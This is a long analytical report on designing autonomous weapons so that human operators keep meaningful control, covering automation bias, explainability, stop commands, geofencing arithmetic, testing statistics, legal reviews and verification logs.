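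Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an operator more likely to rely on AI too much.

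These experiments tested students and online volunteers rather than soldiers, and no lives were at stake. Trained crews ought to do better, but training can also strengthen the bias. The Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Time pressure makes an operator's judgment worse. ICRAC distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence, from slow deliberation, which stress easily disrupts. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may immediately assume he is a fighter, even though a look at the surroundings would show a wolf among his goats. An interface with one large "approve" button and a countdown encourages fast thinking. ICRAC cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly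 less accurate.

Even people who distrust the machine cannot watch it attentively for hours. After the shootdowns, a Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (Boulanin and colleagues). When a system rarely fails, its operators pay less attention to it and lose practice in taking over. Puscas mentions some remedies within the interface, such as making operators search for defined objects or explore anomalies, and prompting them to check the system's status. The specialists she interviewed put more faith in giving operators real work to do, which an occasional pop-up hardly provides.

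Staffing limits what any display can achieve. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for running robots safely, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. Three drones with a payload each would need seven people, and a swarm of fifty such drones would need 101. Armies will not accept that many operators for a swarm, and better automation may allow fewer. Still, it is hard to see how one person could have situational understanding of fifty attacks at once.

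Warnings can't make up for lost attention if there are too many of them, because crews who have seen a lot of false alarms start to ignore real ones. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Boulanin and colleagues cite the case as an example of too little trust in a system, while Puscas blames too much trust, together with an overly complex display that made the climbing airliner seem to be descending towards the ship. The disagreement suggests that "the right amount of trust" is a poor design target. It would be more practical to give operators a quick way to check the fact the decision depends on, in this case whether the airliner was climbing or descending.

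### What machine explanations can tell an operator in seconds

Many developers hope to solve these problems with explainable AI, a family of methods meant to show why a machine-learning program gave a particular answer. One popular method, LIME, changes small parts of the input, for instance by covering patches of a picture, and records how the answer changes. It then lists or highlights the parts that affected the answer most.

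Such methods can expose a bad classifier. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME, trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did. A weapon that recognises tanks by the mud around them would have the same kind of flaw, and this method might find it.

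However, those students knew the field and had time to think. Puscas finds that most explanation tools make sense only to machine-learning experts, and notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable. Tools that highlight the important parts of a picture can be worse. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced what a network had learned with random numbers, and some of these tools still highlighted almost the same areas. An operator would see an outline around the gun barrel and take it as confirmation, even though it revealed little about how the program had reached its answer.

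In a few seconds, an explanation can show which part of the image mattered, what the closest alternative was, or that the scene looks unlike anything in the training data. Even an accurate explanation can't establish that the answer is correct. It also can't show that a truck is carrying soldiers, because the sensor data may not contain that fact. Puscas therefore distinguishes explanation after the event from transparency, which shows what the system is doing in real time and is probably more useful during an operation. Detailed explanations belong in training and in the review after a mission, where people can study them.

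Explanations might also shift blame to the operator. One of the experts Puscas interviewed warned that an operator could be held wholly responsible for a mistake if the weapon appeared fully transparent. That would be unfair to someone who had three seconds to read the explanation. Investigators judging an operator should ask what a trained person could have taken in, which may be much less than what was on the screen.

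### When more information makes decisions worse

Everything added to a display takes attention away from something else. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, who predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Participants who saw how the model calculated its figure were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, apparently because they had too much to take in. A weapon's operator would have even more to take in during combat.

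This is good evidence against showing operators the inner workings of a weapon, and it supports the Panel's decision to ask only that operators understand outcomes. It is weaker evidence against the other items on the display. The Tornado's crew might well have lived if the battery had had the wider air picture, and Puscas cites studies in which people performed better, and took over from the machine more successfully, when they knew how uncertain its output was. A piece of information belongs on the display if it could change the operator's decision. An operator about to approve a strike needs to see the bus on the road but probably doesn't need the munition's battery temperature, unless it signals a fault.

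Designers should display evidence against the attack most prominently, since automation bias already inclines operators towards evidence for it. They can keep the rest one touch away. For some tasks, even the minimum information an operator needs will be more than anyone can absorb before the weapon fires. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, concludes that human control has in some situations become "effectively meaningless". A better screen won't help in those cases, so the designer has to slow the weapon down or limit where and against what it can be used.

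### Questions for the designer

A designer can judge whether a weapon meets the requirement by trying it with ordinary crew members, who should be tired and busy, and asking:

- After looking away for a minute, can they quickly say what mode the weapon is in and what it will do next?
- Can they explain why the weapon selected this object, and name something harmless that would produce the same readings?
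- If a sensor or radio link fails silently, do they notice?
- Do they know how many alarms are likely to be false in this particular operation, as opposed to the trials?
- Does every warning lead them to do something, or have they learned to dismiss some of them?
- Can they check a proposed target against a source that does not depend on the same software?
- When the software is wrong, do they catch the mistake at least as often as people who see only the raw sensor pictures?

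The last question is the hardest to pass. The students in the 1999 experiment would have failed it by 38 percentage points.

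## How to design a weapon its operator can stop and limit

If the munition's operator sees the bus approaching the barn with forty seconds to go, what happens next depends on which commands the manufacturer built in. Either "wait" or "drop this target" would save the passengers. If the only command is "self-destruct", the operator may take twenty of those seconds to decide whether to destroy an expensive weapon on a suspicion.

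### Commands for stopping an attack

The Panel asks for options to intervene and leaves designers to work out which ones a weapon needs. A weapon that searches for targets probably needs four commands:

- suspend: the weapon holds fire but keeps flying and sending pictures;
- drop: the weapon gives up one target and doesn't select the same object again;
- narrow: the weapon removes a type of target from its list or leaves part of the search area, for instance after a report of refugees on a road;
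- deactivate: the weapon ends its mission and makes its warhead safe.

The operator should be able to suspend an attack with one action and no confirmation, because suspending does the least harm if the operator is wrong. Firing should take at least as much effort as stopping.

The commands also have to work late in an attack. Drone crews with laser-guided missiles sometimes "shift cold", moving the laser spot to empty ground so that a missile already in flight follows it there. Every weapon reaches a point after which it can no longer turn away, and designers should work out how long before that point the operator must send the command. If a satellite link takes one second in each direction, the operator sees a bus approaching the target one second late, and the command takes another second to reach the weapon.

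American policy covers part of this. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive now in force, calls for people to be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". That phrase is too narrow, because the operator also needs to be able to stop a weapon that is doing exactly what its designers intended, like the munition in the bus example.

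### How much time a veto needs

Defenders have a fixed amount of time to respond to an incoming missile, and designers can divide it among the steps of the response. In an example with invented figures, a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 15 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. The crew and the software need 10 seconds to classify it. The ship has to engage it at least 3 kilometres out, a distance the missile covers in the last 10 seconds. That leaves 30 seconds in which someone could veto the shot.

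A trained operator can do a lot in 30 seconds, such as checking whether the object is on an airline route or answers a friend-or-foe query. But if ten missiles arrive at once, a single operator has 3 seconds for each. Other changes also affect the result:

| Situation | Time left for a veto |
|---|---|
| One missile, as above | 30 seconds |
| The radar detects it at 30 km | 80 seconds |
| The radar detects it at 6 km | none |
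| The missile flies twice as fast | 10 seconds |
| Ten missiles, one operator | 3 seconds each |
| Ten missiles, five operators | 15 seconds each |

Doubling the missile's speed cuts the time left to respond by two thirds, because people and computers still need 10 seconds to classify it. Better sensors help more than a faster operator could.

A veto is only nominal if the weapon gives the operator too little time to notice a mistake, understand it and act. ICRAC asks for enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target. Three seconds are enough to press a button when a computer prompts the operator, but Roff and Moyes do not count that as control. Designers can measure how much time operators need by timing tired crews. If most operators need 8 seconds to spot a friendly aircraft among the missile tracks, the operator in the example has a real veto over three objects at most.

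People then have to exercise control before the attack, while they have time to think, by choosing which kinds of object the weapon may engage, in which directions it may fire, and how many minutes it may stay in automatic mode. Designers can also let the operator veto a group of shots at once. If a friendly helicopter is returning from the north, one command that blocks fire to the north is more useful than ten separate vetoes.

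Armed forces already work in roughly this way. Boulanin and colleagues found that existing weapons typically fire by themselves only at predefined objects, and only where the targeting cycle is too short for a person. The American directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it makes an exception for the same situation. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only "materiel" targets, meaning objects. The exemption therefore covers the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to catch a mistake. That is reasonable for a gun that can only engage missiles, but much less so if "materiel" includes aircraft with people in them, like the two that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

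In attack, unlike defence, the enemy does not determine how quickly the operator must decide. A loitering munition can circle while its operator looks again, so there is rarely a good reason to have it strike automatically unless someone objects in time. Designers could instead make such weapons hold fire until the operator approves the strike. The army would miss some targets as a result, but the same default on a missile-defence gun could lead to the loss of the ship it protects.

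### When something fails or the link goes dead

Designers also have to decide in advance what a weapon does when nobody can give it a command. The American directive's list of what can go wrong, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), includes human error, coding errors, lost communications, cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys. The enemy causes several of these on purpose, so a low failure rate on a quiet test range is weak evidence of how often the weapon will fail in war.

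iPRAW's call for an immediate halt after a failure fits with *Filling the Empty Box*, an article by Amoroso and Tamburrini for the European Society of International Law (ESIL). The article treats human control as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on people or objects protected by law.

A gun on a deck can stop firing, but a munition in the air has to come down somewhere, and blowing itself up over a town is not a safe default. It could fly back, crash in a place its operator chose before launch, or land with its fuse disabled. The CCW's amended protocol on mines defines three relevant terms. A munition self-destructs if it blows itself up, self-neutralises if a mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivates if an essential part such as a battery runs out. Self-deactivation is the most dependable because it doesn't need working software, but somebody still has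 to clear the explosives.

The halt is hardest to accept for a ship's gun, since a missile may already be approaching when the display fails. One compromise would be to stop the gun but let the captain restart it with a single action, knowing that the crew would be firing without a working display. Even that takes seconds the ship may not have, and some navies would surely prefer a gun that keeps firing.

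A 2012 rule from the US Department of Defense provides an official model for handling a lost radio link. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If communications failed, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish its attack on the truck its operator had chosen, but could not look for another one. A manufacturer would have to add some details, such as ensuring that a drone that loses sight of the truck behind a building does not attack a similar truck that comes out on the other side. The operator's choice should also expire after a short time, because the truck may reach a market square.

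When a weapon selects its own targets, no human has chosen them beforehand, so its designers have to choose between two kinds of signal for controlling it. With a stop signal, the weapon continues until it is ordered to stop, which means the operator can't stop it if the enemy jams the signal. With a permission signal, the weapon needs a new message every few seconds to continue, so jamming stops it. The Panel's requirement favours permission signals wherever civilians may be present, because operators need an option to intervene that the enemy can't block. Both kinds of signal need encryption, since an enemy who could forge them could disarm the weapon or, worse, keep it attacking.

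### Boxed autonomy and its arithmetic

The other way to control a weapon is to limit in advance what it can do. Engineers can turn the parameters in the SIPRI and ICRC scheme into a target list, a geofence (a boundary the navigation software keeps the weapon within), a timer and a counter that ends the mission after a set number of strikes. The geofence and the timer make up the Panel's "boxed autonomy".

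A munition that searches 100 square kilometres of countryside, with 5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, passes 500 vehicles. If its software has a 0.1% chance of mistaking each vehicle for a target, the expected number of wrong targets is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39%. A commander who reduces the area to 10 square kilometres cuts the number of vehicles to 50, the expected number of wrong targets to 0.05, and the chance of at least one to about 5%.

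That is a large gain, but the weapon is no more accurate than before. It still misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand, and nobody can predict which one. The commander has only given it fewer chances to make a mistake, which is why iPRAW denied that a box makes the system itself more predictable.

The ICRC also wants strict constraints to keep the number of possible outcomes small, because the user must judge every possible strike in advance. An officer can inspect 10 square kilometres with a reconnaissance drone before the launch, but inspecting 100 is hardly feasible. A small box makes the mission more predictable for the commander even though the software stays the same. The two positions are compatible, but people who say a box makes a weapon "predictable" tend to confuse them.

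What is in the box also matters more than its size. In a town with 100 vehicles per square kilometre, the smaller box would contain 1,000 vehicles and the expected number of wrong targets would rise to 1, twice the figure for the large stretch of countryside. A rule that limited only the area would allow the weapon to be used there.

Longer searches also increase the expected number of mistakes, because new vehicles keep entering the area. If all the vehicles there are replaced every half hour, the munition passes four sets of them in two hours, and the expected number of mistakes rises to 2 in the large area and 0.2 in the small one. A commander who cuts the area to a tenth but lets the munition search ten times as long can expect the same number of mistakes as before. Parked vehicles add fewer mistakes, provided the software classifies the same car the same way on each pass.

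The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that all the errors come from excavators, which the software always mistakes for tanks, and that one search area in twenty contains a building site with ten excavators. The average is still 0.5 wrong targets per mission, but nineteen missions in twenty have no wrong targets and the other has ten. A smaller search area doesn't help if the building site is inside it, and sending more munitions with the same software makes the result worse.

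A limit on the number of strikes is the best protection against this. If the weapon needs a new order after each strike, it can hit only one excavator before someone has a chance to see the wreck and stop the attack. A munition with a single warhead can strike only once, but an army that launches twenty of them can still make twenty strikes.

Navigation errors can move the box itself. A false satellite signal could lead a munition to search the next valley while its software reports that it is inside the box. The weapon should therefore check its position a second way, such as against images of the terrain, and treat any disagreement as a sign that it is outside the box. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, Cook proposes testing human control by time, geography and discernment. Adding discernment is sensible because limits on time and area reveal little about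 the weapon's own errors.

### The case from jamming, speed and swarms

Officers have a serious objection to these requirements. If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, and jamming is widespread in the war in Ukraine. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target there from between 10 and 20% to around 70 or 80%. The share rose because a drone that steers itself no longer needs a stable link, and armies will be reluctant to give up that gain.

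The trend continued in 2026. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes growing use of AI homing and explains why jamming may lose its effect. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the drones can now find their way by comparing the ground with stored images, so they depend less on satellite signals.

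However, most of this evidence concerns steering, not the choice of target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that people still flew the drones manually to the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), still found that the technology could not fully replace the operator. Homing on a target that a person has chosen doesn't make a weapon autonomous, and the American rule of 2012 would have allowed it. The operator does lose the veto for the last few seconds, much as a gunner does after firing a shell. That loss matters if a bus appears, but it is much smaller than the loss from letting the drone choose what to attack.

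Designers can also counter jamming while keeping a person in control. By 2025 both sides were flying large numbers of drones that unroll an optical fibre behind them. Jammers cannot cut that link, so the operator keeps both the video and the stop command until impact. The fibre adds weight, snags on trees and limits the range, so it is unsuitable for strikes hundreds of kilometres away. At longer ranges, designers can protect the stop command better than the video, because the command is only a few bytes and can be sent slowly and repeatedly on many frequencies. But an operator without video may not know when to send it.

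In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets, but analysts cited in the brief think Russia is using its recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

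In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues reported that military experts at the GGE saw no use for a "fully" autonomous weapon, since commanders always want some control. Valle's article likewise calls full autonomy hardly desirable from a military point of view. Commanders probably still want control, but the Russian designs suggest that some will give it up when the drone would otherwise not reach its target.

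In defence, speed is a strong argument against requiring an operator to approve every shot. On 28 August 2026 Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 strike drones, about 70% of them jet-powered, and seven missile drones, most of them aimed at Kyiv (Kryzhanivska). In the earlier example, a jet-powered drone flying at 100 metres per second would leave the operator 110 seconds for a veto. If all 96 drones came at one operator together, the operator would have little more than one second for each. Real air defences divide the work among many crews, but requiring approval for every shot would still let drones through. The Panel's approach doesn't require it for interceptors. But the limits on an interceptor used over a city must account for where wreckage and stray rounds land.

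Speed is a weaker reason to automate attacks than defenses, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Attacks on mobile rocket launchers and mortar crews are exceptions, because these targets can leave before anyone has time to check the launch point.

Swarms combine both problems. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Soldiers set the target, and the drones coordinated the strike among themselves. One person can supervise three drones but could hardly supervise three hundred. The ICRC says that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone, so users could predict their effects only as probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning.

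The ICRC's conclusion seems right for a swarm that freely chooses targets over a wide area, but engineers can build a more limited one. The operator needs one command that suspends all the drones. A cap on strikes also has to hold when jamming prevents the drones from sharing their strike counts. The simplest solution is to divide the allowed strikes among the drones before launch. If the commander allows five strikes, the crew arms five drones and the other fifteen only search.

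UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* raises the question of how a country should balance survival, autonomy and ethics when its existence is at stake. Part of the answer is that much of the fighting takes place among Ukraine's own citizens. GIGA finds that the autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. Limits on a weapon's area of operation would barely hinder an army in a strip of trenches that civilians left years ago, which is also where autonomy helps most against jamming.

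The replies don't fully remove the objection. If a launcher is moving far behind the front, beyond the reach of any cable and under heavy jamming, a weapon that meets the Panel's requirements will sometimes have to let it escape. The launcher may then fire at a city. Supporters of the rule should admit this drawback, because armed forces already know about it.

### What a software update can remove

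An army that accepts these requirements in peacetime could drop many of them in war without building a new weapon, depending on where the designers put each limit.

| Requirement | In software, where an update can remove it | In hardware, where it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The target profile | Hardly possible, beyond the choice of sensor |
| Area | The geofence | The range of the weapon |
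| Duration | A timer | The amount of fuel or battery power |
| Number of strikes | A counter | The number of armed warheads |
| Approval of each strike | A step in the program | A firing circuit that needs a coded signal from the operator's console |
| Stop command and link-loss default | The program that handles commands | A separate receiver that can cut power to the fuse |
| Self-deactivation | A programmed shutdown | A fuse battery that runs down |

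Hardware limits are harder to remove than software limits, but they are also cruder. A munition with a range of 50 kilometres can reach almost 8,000 square kilometres, and limiting its fuel does not keep it out of villages within that area. Almost nothing physical restricts what the weapon identifies as a target. This is a particular problem for missile defence, where the operator's veto is weakest and most of the control has to come from the list of targets, because an update could add small boats to that list overnight.

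Under the US Department of Defense directive, a weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive also calls for protection against tampering. This keeps out hackers but not the weapon's owners, who control access to it and are the people most likely to lift a limit. Designers can at least slow the owners down by putting the firing circuit and the stop receiver on separate hardware that the main computer cannot reprogram.

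Software updates are of limited use for adding control after a weapon is built. If a manufacturer leaves out the radio receiver to save weight, no new software will let an operator call the weapon back. The duty to design for intervention therefore has to apply before production starts, when including a receiver adds a few grams and some expense.

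## How to check that a design keeps human control

Checks on human control have to begin with the first specification, because adding a part such as a radio receiver costs little while the weapon is still a drawing but a great deal once the factory has delivered a thousand of them. *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a British government paper for the GGE's August 2018 session, maps the stages. According to Kelsey Atherton in C4ISRNET, a news site on military technology, the paper starts with political and military policy, then moves through research, project management, written requirements, detailed design, legal review, and training that covers the weapon's limitations and modes.

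Atherton calls this almost a "human-in-the-code" model, because human control in the paper includes control that people exercised earlier, when they programmed the weapon and set its rules. A weapon could therefore pass every stage even if nobody supervised it in combat. The stages are still a useful guide if the checks at each one cover the Panel's two requirements, situational understanding and options for intervention.

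### Requirements and development

Testers cannot measure whether a weapon meets a contract that only demands "appropriate human control". A ministry could instead require (with invented figures) that a trained operator, six hours into a night shift, notices at least 90% of wrongly selected vehicles and can suspend the attack as late as four seconds before impact. The manufacturer can then estimate the cost, and the ministry can refuse a weapon that fails. If the contract omits this requirement, the ministry will have to pay extra for it later.

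The British paper links the requirements to research on who will use the weapon and where. A display that engineers can read at their desks may be illegible in a moving vehicle at night, so crews should try a mock-up while the design can still change.

Developers should also record what their training data contain. If every picture of a tank comes from a desert in summer, testers know to try pictures of tanks in snow. In 2021, iPRAW recommended that states examine the training data as well as the software. It expected testing to need "fundamentally different practices and criteria" from those for traditional weapons.

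### Testing the crew together with the weapon

The software's own errors may be too rare to show how a crew deals with them, so testers have to plant some. In a simulator, they can mix 100 wrong targets into several days of correct ones and count how many the crew rejects. If the crew rejects 90, its true success rate probably lies between about 82 and 95%. But a crew in service might see one error a month. Planting many close together makes the crew look better than it is, because people who have just caught one mistake look harder for the next.

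Testers can multiply the software's error rate by the share of mistakes that crews miss only if crews catch the software's real mistakes as easily as planted ones. If the software selects a wrong target once in 1,000 cases and crews catch nine planted mistakes in ten, this calculation gives one wrong strike in 10,000 selections. The true rate could be higher, because the software and the operator may both misidentify an object such as an excavator half hidden by trees. Testers should therefore plant pictures that the software actually got wrong.

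### What a clean test record shows about rare errors

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to keep the upper limit at 0.1%.

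Even a 0.1% error rate is high for a weapon that searches for targets. The munition in the earlier example passed 500 vehicles, and at that rate it had a 39% chance of wrongly selecting at least one. For that chance to fall to 1%, the software could wrongly select no more than one vehicle in 50,000. Testers would need 150,000 trials without an error to support that lower rate.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could still be 3/60, or 5%. If none did, the trials provide no evidence about fog. The trials must be independent, too. If the same 30 trucks each drive past the sensor 100 times and the software always classifies the same truck in the same way, the test counts as about 30 trials and the bound is roughly 10%.

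Simulators can run millions of trials, but they only test the weapon against objects that someone thought to include. Enemy interference is one reason the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Once enemies find a decoy that the software always attacks, they can put it wherever they like, and the average failure rate is no longer a good guide to how often the weapon will fail.

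*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the UN institute's research, concludes that tests cannot necessarily validate a complex system against everything it might encounter. It adds that although everyone knows autonomous systems fail, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a particular failure that nobody could have anticipated. Listing the tested conditions in the weapon's approval would help a little. If the approval covered only clear weather, a commander who used the weapon in fog would have taken a known risk.

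### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies early enough for designers to act on the result.

In Britain, serving military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews, as Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told Parliament in September 2022. These lawyers know how armed forces fight and can see secret test results, but they work for the ministry that wants the weapon.

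A lawyer reviewing an ordinary shell can mostly rely on the engineers' description of its weight and blast, but whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends partly on its error rate. Nobody can direct a weapon at a specific military objective if it too often mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. The reviewers therefore need the test data, the target profile, and an engineer who can explain both.

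### What the Panel found in five cases

The Panel's 2021 study shows that states carry out these checks unevenly. Vadim Kozyulin studied Russia, Heigo Sato studied Japan, Binxin Zhang studied China, and Lydia Wachs studied the United States, as well as Germany together with the EU. They read laws, official statements and news reports in each country's language. The table lists the Panel's findings alongside later changes.

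| Case | Findings in 2021 | Changes since |
|---|---|---|
| China | A party to Additional Protocol I; its known rules on testing military equipment do not mention legal review | In 2022 it proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features |
| Japan | A party; it stated that it reviews weapons and proposed including reviews in the CCW's annual reporting | In 2025 the defence ministry issued guidelines with legal and technical reviews for high-risk AI equipment in development |
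| Russia | A party; it regards the duty to review as customary law and assesses prototypes for properties such as distinction | In 2022 the defence ministry adopted a policy on weapons that use AI |
| United States | Not a party; its own directives require legal review | In June 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of directive 3000.09 |
| Germany and the EU | Germany, a party, has had a formal review procedure since 2015–16 | The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not cover purely military systems |

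The Chinese proposal would ban fewer weapons than it appears to. One of the five features that define a banned weapon is that nobody can stop it once it has started, so a weapon with a stop command would probably fall outside the ban even if it selected its own targets. Japan's guidelines come closest to what the Panel wanted because they apply during development, but they are a ministry's internal rules.

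German and American reviewers consider only the usual, intended uses of a weapon. This is reasonable for a rifle, which anyone can misuse. But the usual use of an autonomous weapon includes tired operators who approve its suggestions by reflex, and a review will miss this if it assumes operators are attentive. The Panel also quoted a 2019 study for the US Congress that concluded AI testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

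The five cases leave out Israel and Turkey, which both make loitering munitions. Published rules also do not fully show what states do in practice. Some Chinese regulations are classified, so China may have a rule on legal review that outsiders have never seen.

### How the United States applies directive 3000.09

Under the American directive, senior officials have to review and approve most autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a working group now supports these officials and advises on whether a weapon needs the review at all. The group includes lawyers, operational testers and representatives of the Joint Staff. The Department of Defense also requires the review for existing weapons that are modified to become autonomous, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by adding autonomy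 later.

However, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or every weapon with those features had received a waiver. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons may partly explain this. In 2023, eleven years after the policy began, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review.

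On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order also requires a yearly review, which is sensible for rules about software. But the order also aims to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg 2026) describes a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

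In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, to make allies close their bases to American forces. He gave no example of this, but the risk follows from the same weaknesses that make testing difficult.

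The Senate's armed services committee wants to keep the review. Its draft defence bill, finished in June, would write the process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let operators supervise and intervene. The military would also collect data on failures and near misses. The draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds, which would make large numbers of realistic trials much harder to run.

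The pressure for speed continued with a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval is easier to defend for these weapons than for those that hunt vehicles, because drones have nobody aboard.

A review also covers only what its definitions include. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means creates a critical gap. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that commands many drones at once. If that software chooses the targets, reviewing each drone separately would miss the most important decision.

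### Fielding and updates

Once units receive a weapon, they should report its mistakes to the people who tested it. If software that made no errors in 3,000 trials wrongly targets three of the first 200 vehicles it encounters in service, the trials evidently did not match conditions in the war, and the army should restrict the weapon until it knows what caused the mistakes.

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier trials. A neural network retrained on pictures of snow may start to misread desert scenes it used to get right. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again at zero, but an army that updates its drones every week can't repeat thousands of field trials each time. It can instead run recorded sensor data from all previous tests through the new version overnight and compare the results. It should repeat the live trials with crews if the results differ, or if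 the update affects the types of target, the display or the stop command.

Many small updates can add up to a different weapon. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one they approved, as they do under the American directive, and not just with the version before it.

### Why other states cannot see human control

A foreign inspector who watches a drone wait for its operator's approval learns little about what it will do in the next attack, because its owner can change the software overnight.

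Access to the source code would not be enough either. Inspectors would have to confirm that the weapon runs this code, work out what its neural network does, and make sure that nobody replaces the software after they leave. The owner would also have to reveal the target profile, from which an enemy could learn how to disguise its tanks. If a command system selects the targets, as CSIS expects, inspectors could take apart every drone without finding the targeting software.

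A weapon's behaviour in combat also may not show whether a person controls it. A drone that still hits its target under heavy jamming may have chosen the target itself or homed in on one that a person marked a minute earlier. Radio traffic is weak evidence of human control, because a weapon can send video to someone who has no power to stop it.

### Logs, shared practices and inspections

States could still give each other some evidence, at different costs in secrecy.

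| Remedy | What outsiders learn | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared review practices | How a state says it checks its weapons | Very little, unless the state adds its test conditions |
| Sealed logs | Nothing at first; after an inquiry, what the operator saw and ordered | Sensor quality, target profiles and tactics, once someone opens the log |
| Inspection after an incident | The probable cause of one strike | Weaknesses of the weapon that an enemy could exploit |

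Sharing review practices is the easiest of these. In *UK Intervention Item 5 Topic 6 Risk Mitigation and Confidence Building Measures*, the UK Government told the GGE that Britain, Australia and the United States had already submitted papers on their national practices, and argued that a common manual on the law and best practice would help to build confidence. Such papers help governments that have no review process of their own, but outsiders can't tell from them whether anyone follows the procedures they describe. Publishing test results would be more convincing but also more dangerous, because if a state's list of test conditions left out fog, for example, its enemies would know to attack in fog.

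Logs could provide evidence about particular strikes. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of ICRAC proposed that states record each engagement and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record. Any change to the record changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. The state keeps the record secret unless an inquiry asks for it, and the inquiry can then check that nobody has altered it since the deposit.

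The fingerprint does not prove that the record was true when it was made. A program could log an approval that no person gave, and a state could leave out a strike it wanted to hide. Munitions also destroy their own recorders, so the log has to be kept at the operator's console, where it will have gaps whenever jamming cuts the link. Investigators would need to compare the log with wreckage, witness accounts and data from other sensors.

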